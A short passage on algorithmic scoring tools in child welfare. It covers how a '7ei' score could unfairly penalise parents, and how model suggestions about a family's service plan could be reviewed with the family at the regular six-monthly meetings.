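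The 7ei tool could also work against parents. A parent who disagrees that trauma explains a child's behaviour might get a low score for "perspective shift", even if the parent is right. Caseworkers in Washington State had similarly scored parents on how well they cooperated, without the parents' input. Letting parents see and respond to their 7ei scores would reduce this risk, though staff might then speak less openly in the meetings.

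Parents' wishes are not a complete guide either, because a parent who is hurting a child may want the agency to know as little as possible. Children, foster parents and birth parents can want different things from the same tool.

The Canadian service plan is a practical way to involve families because caseworkers already review it with them every six months. If a model suggested that a plan no longer fitted, the caseworker could bring the suggestion to that meeting and ask the parents whether they agreed. The parents could point out unrecorded progress or problems they wanted help with. The agency and the family might both want to close the case sooner, but the parents could object if the agency was closing it to save money.
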